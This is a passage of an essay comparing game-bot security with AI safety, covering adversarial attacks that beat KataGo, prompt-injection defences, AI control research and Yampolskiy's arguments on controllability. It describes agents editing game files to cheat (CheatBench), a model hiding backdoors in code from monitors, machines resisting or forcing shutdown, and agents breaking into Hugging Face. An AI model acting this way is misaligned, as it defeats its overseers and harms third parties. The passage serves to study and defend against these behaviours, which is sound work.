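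Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One of the others alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings of stones. The researchers built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. It reached the level of top human players when it searched deeply.

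New attacks beat all three defences:

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on cyclic positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
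| Same program | New cyclic attack, "atari" | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | "Atari" | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was the only one that didn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because a rule of Go forbids repeating an earlier position.

The nine-round defence beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, but what it learned about one ring didn't carry over to slightly different ones. Tseng and colleagues, who say that people find all these rings about equally easy to handle, suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that trains against itself meets only opponents that play the way it does, so it may never explore the positions it evaluates worst.

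The defences still made attacks harder. The "atari" attack almost stopped working when the defender searched more, and attacking the retrained versions of KataGo took more computing for each gain in win rate. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so faster ways of finding attacks might lead to better defences. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches, without training an opponent, for situations that a game-playing program handles badly.

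KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks are significantly stronger and misread fewer complicated fights. There appears to be no published test of them against cyclic attacks, and the vision transformer result is a reason not to assume they are immune.

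Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy place to build a robust program because the rules are fixed, an attacker has few possible moves, and the best programs are far better than people. If defences fail in Go, the researchers expect worse results in open-ended settings. Wang and colleagues had been more cautious because Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. The experiments show that superhuman performance doesn't guarantee robustness, but they can't show how often other systems will fail.

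These attacks come from a different line of research than Yampolskiy's work, though both involve programs that play games. Wang and colleagues trace their idea to Szegedy's altered pictures, and their method to a 2020 study in which Adam Gleave and others trained simulated robots to make their opponents stumble. Neither Go paper discusses bot detection in its review of earlier work. The researchers included Gleave, whose nonprofit FAR.AI works on AI safety, and Stuart Russell, so in this case people already worried about AI safety took a method from adversarial machine learning.

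### What the bot analogy gets right

The Go attacks resemble the contest between poker sites and WinHoldEm users, who looked for ways around the sites' scans. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* compares its rounds of attack and defence to a similar arms race in cybersecurity. In both cases, a defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one.

A casino's better defence against bots that might read other players' cards from its network traffic is never to send those cards. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports something similar for AI agents that read emails or web pages in which an attacker may have planted instructions. Its attacking program rewrites the planted text until it gets past whatever detector is in use. Retraining the detector only starts the process again, because "the attacker always moves last". The strongest defences tested restrict where an agent may get the details of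 an action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, the account number for a payment can't come from an incoming email.

### When the program is the adversary

The analogy fails because there may be no human opponent to deter when an AI is misaligned. A casino can ban a bot's owner, seize the winnings or make cheating cost more than it earns, and the bot has no plans of its own once the owner gives up. A misaligned AI may act against the company running it even if the company wants it to behave well.

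Researchers on superintelligence explained this without referring to attackers. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources, because both would help it reach that goal. Burden and his co-authors use an analysis by Soares and colleagues to explain how this complicates even an off switch. The machine has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch if its goals favor carrying on, and a reason to make them press it if its goals favor being switched off. If designers adjust the goals to make the machine indifferent between the two, it may take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the result isn't among the best.

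*CheatBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents cheat when nobody has asked them to, unlike poker bots, whose operators want them to cheat. It gives an agent a winning position in chess or Go against a strong program and asks it to finish the game. The agent can make moves, take notes and open files, including files that control the game and the opponent. Editing these files can change how the opponent plays. The test counts how often agents edit them, ask the opponent for help with a move or try to get help from another chess or Go program.

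In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research built a threat model around this kind of opponent. They assumed that a powerful language model was trying to hide backdoors in the code it wrote, and tested ways to catch it using a weaker model that they trusted and a small amount of checking by people. Their work applies security thinking to the AI itself, and resembles what Yampolskiy wanted in 2011 when he treated confinement as a security problem.

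An AI company can read its model's output, test thousands of copies and retrain the model, while a casino sees only what a stranger's computer sends. But bot researchers have real examples to study. Gianvecchio and colleagues could buy a World of Warcraft bot and record it for 40 hours. Nobody has a confirmed example of a superintelligent system that is hiding its goals, so researchers have to train a detector for one on substitutes.

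A single event can be both a security failure and a safety failure. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was a security failure because they got through Hugging Face's defences, and a safety failure because OpenAI hadn't kept them under control.

### Yampolskiy's later work

Yampolskiy continued to connect the two subjects in a 2016 article on AI safety and cybersecurity, which collected failures of AI systems, from a Soviet warning system's false alarm of a nuclear attack in 1983 to a Microsoft chatbot that posted abuse on Twitter in 2016. He predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious. The list shows that systems often fail at the task they were built for, but it can't establish a failure rate. More companies use AI every year and journalists report on it more, so the number of known failures would rise even if each system became safer.

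The article also contains his clearest argument from security. Security experts try to reduce the number of successful attacks, and a bank can survive a few. He argued that for a superintelligent system the acceptable number is zero, because one failure might be impossible to recover from, and that no security system has ever stopped every attack.

In "On Controllability of AI" (2020) and a 2024 book, he extended this into a claim that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He asked what a self-driving car should do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. An "aligned" car works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. A car with delegated control takes the passenger to a gym without waiting for orders. In his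 view, each step makes the car more sensible but leaves the passenger with less control.

He also offered a proof that complete explicit control is impossible. If a person orders a machine to disobey, it fails to follow the order whether it obeys or not. The proof is correct, but it shows very little about danger. No machine can carry out a contradictory order, but it can still respond safely, as a car would by ignoring the order and parking.

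Muehlhauser had already made the most important reply in their 2013 interview by asking whether the risk could be small enough to accept. Proving that perfect control is impossible doesn't settle that question, since people fly in aircraft that nobody can guarantee won't crash. Yampolskiy answers that an air crash kills hundreds of people and everyone else can learn from it, while the failure he fears might kill everyone. That is a reason to demand a much lower risk than in aviation, but his impossibility arguments don't show how low the risk could be.
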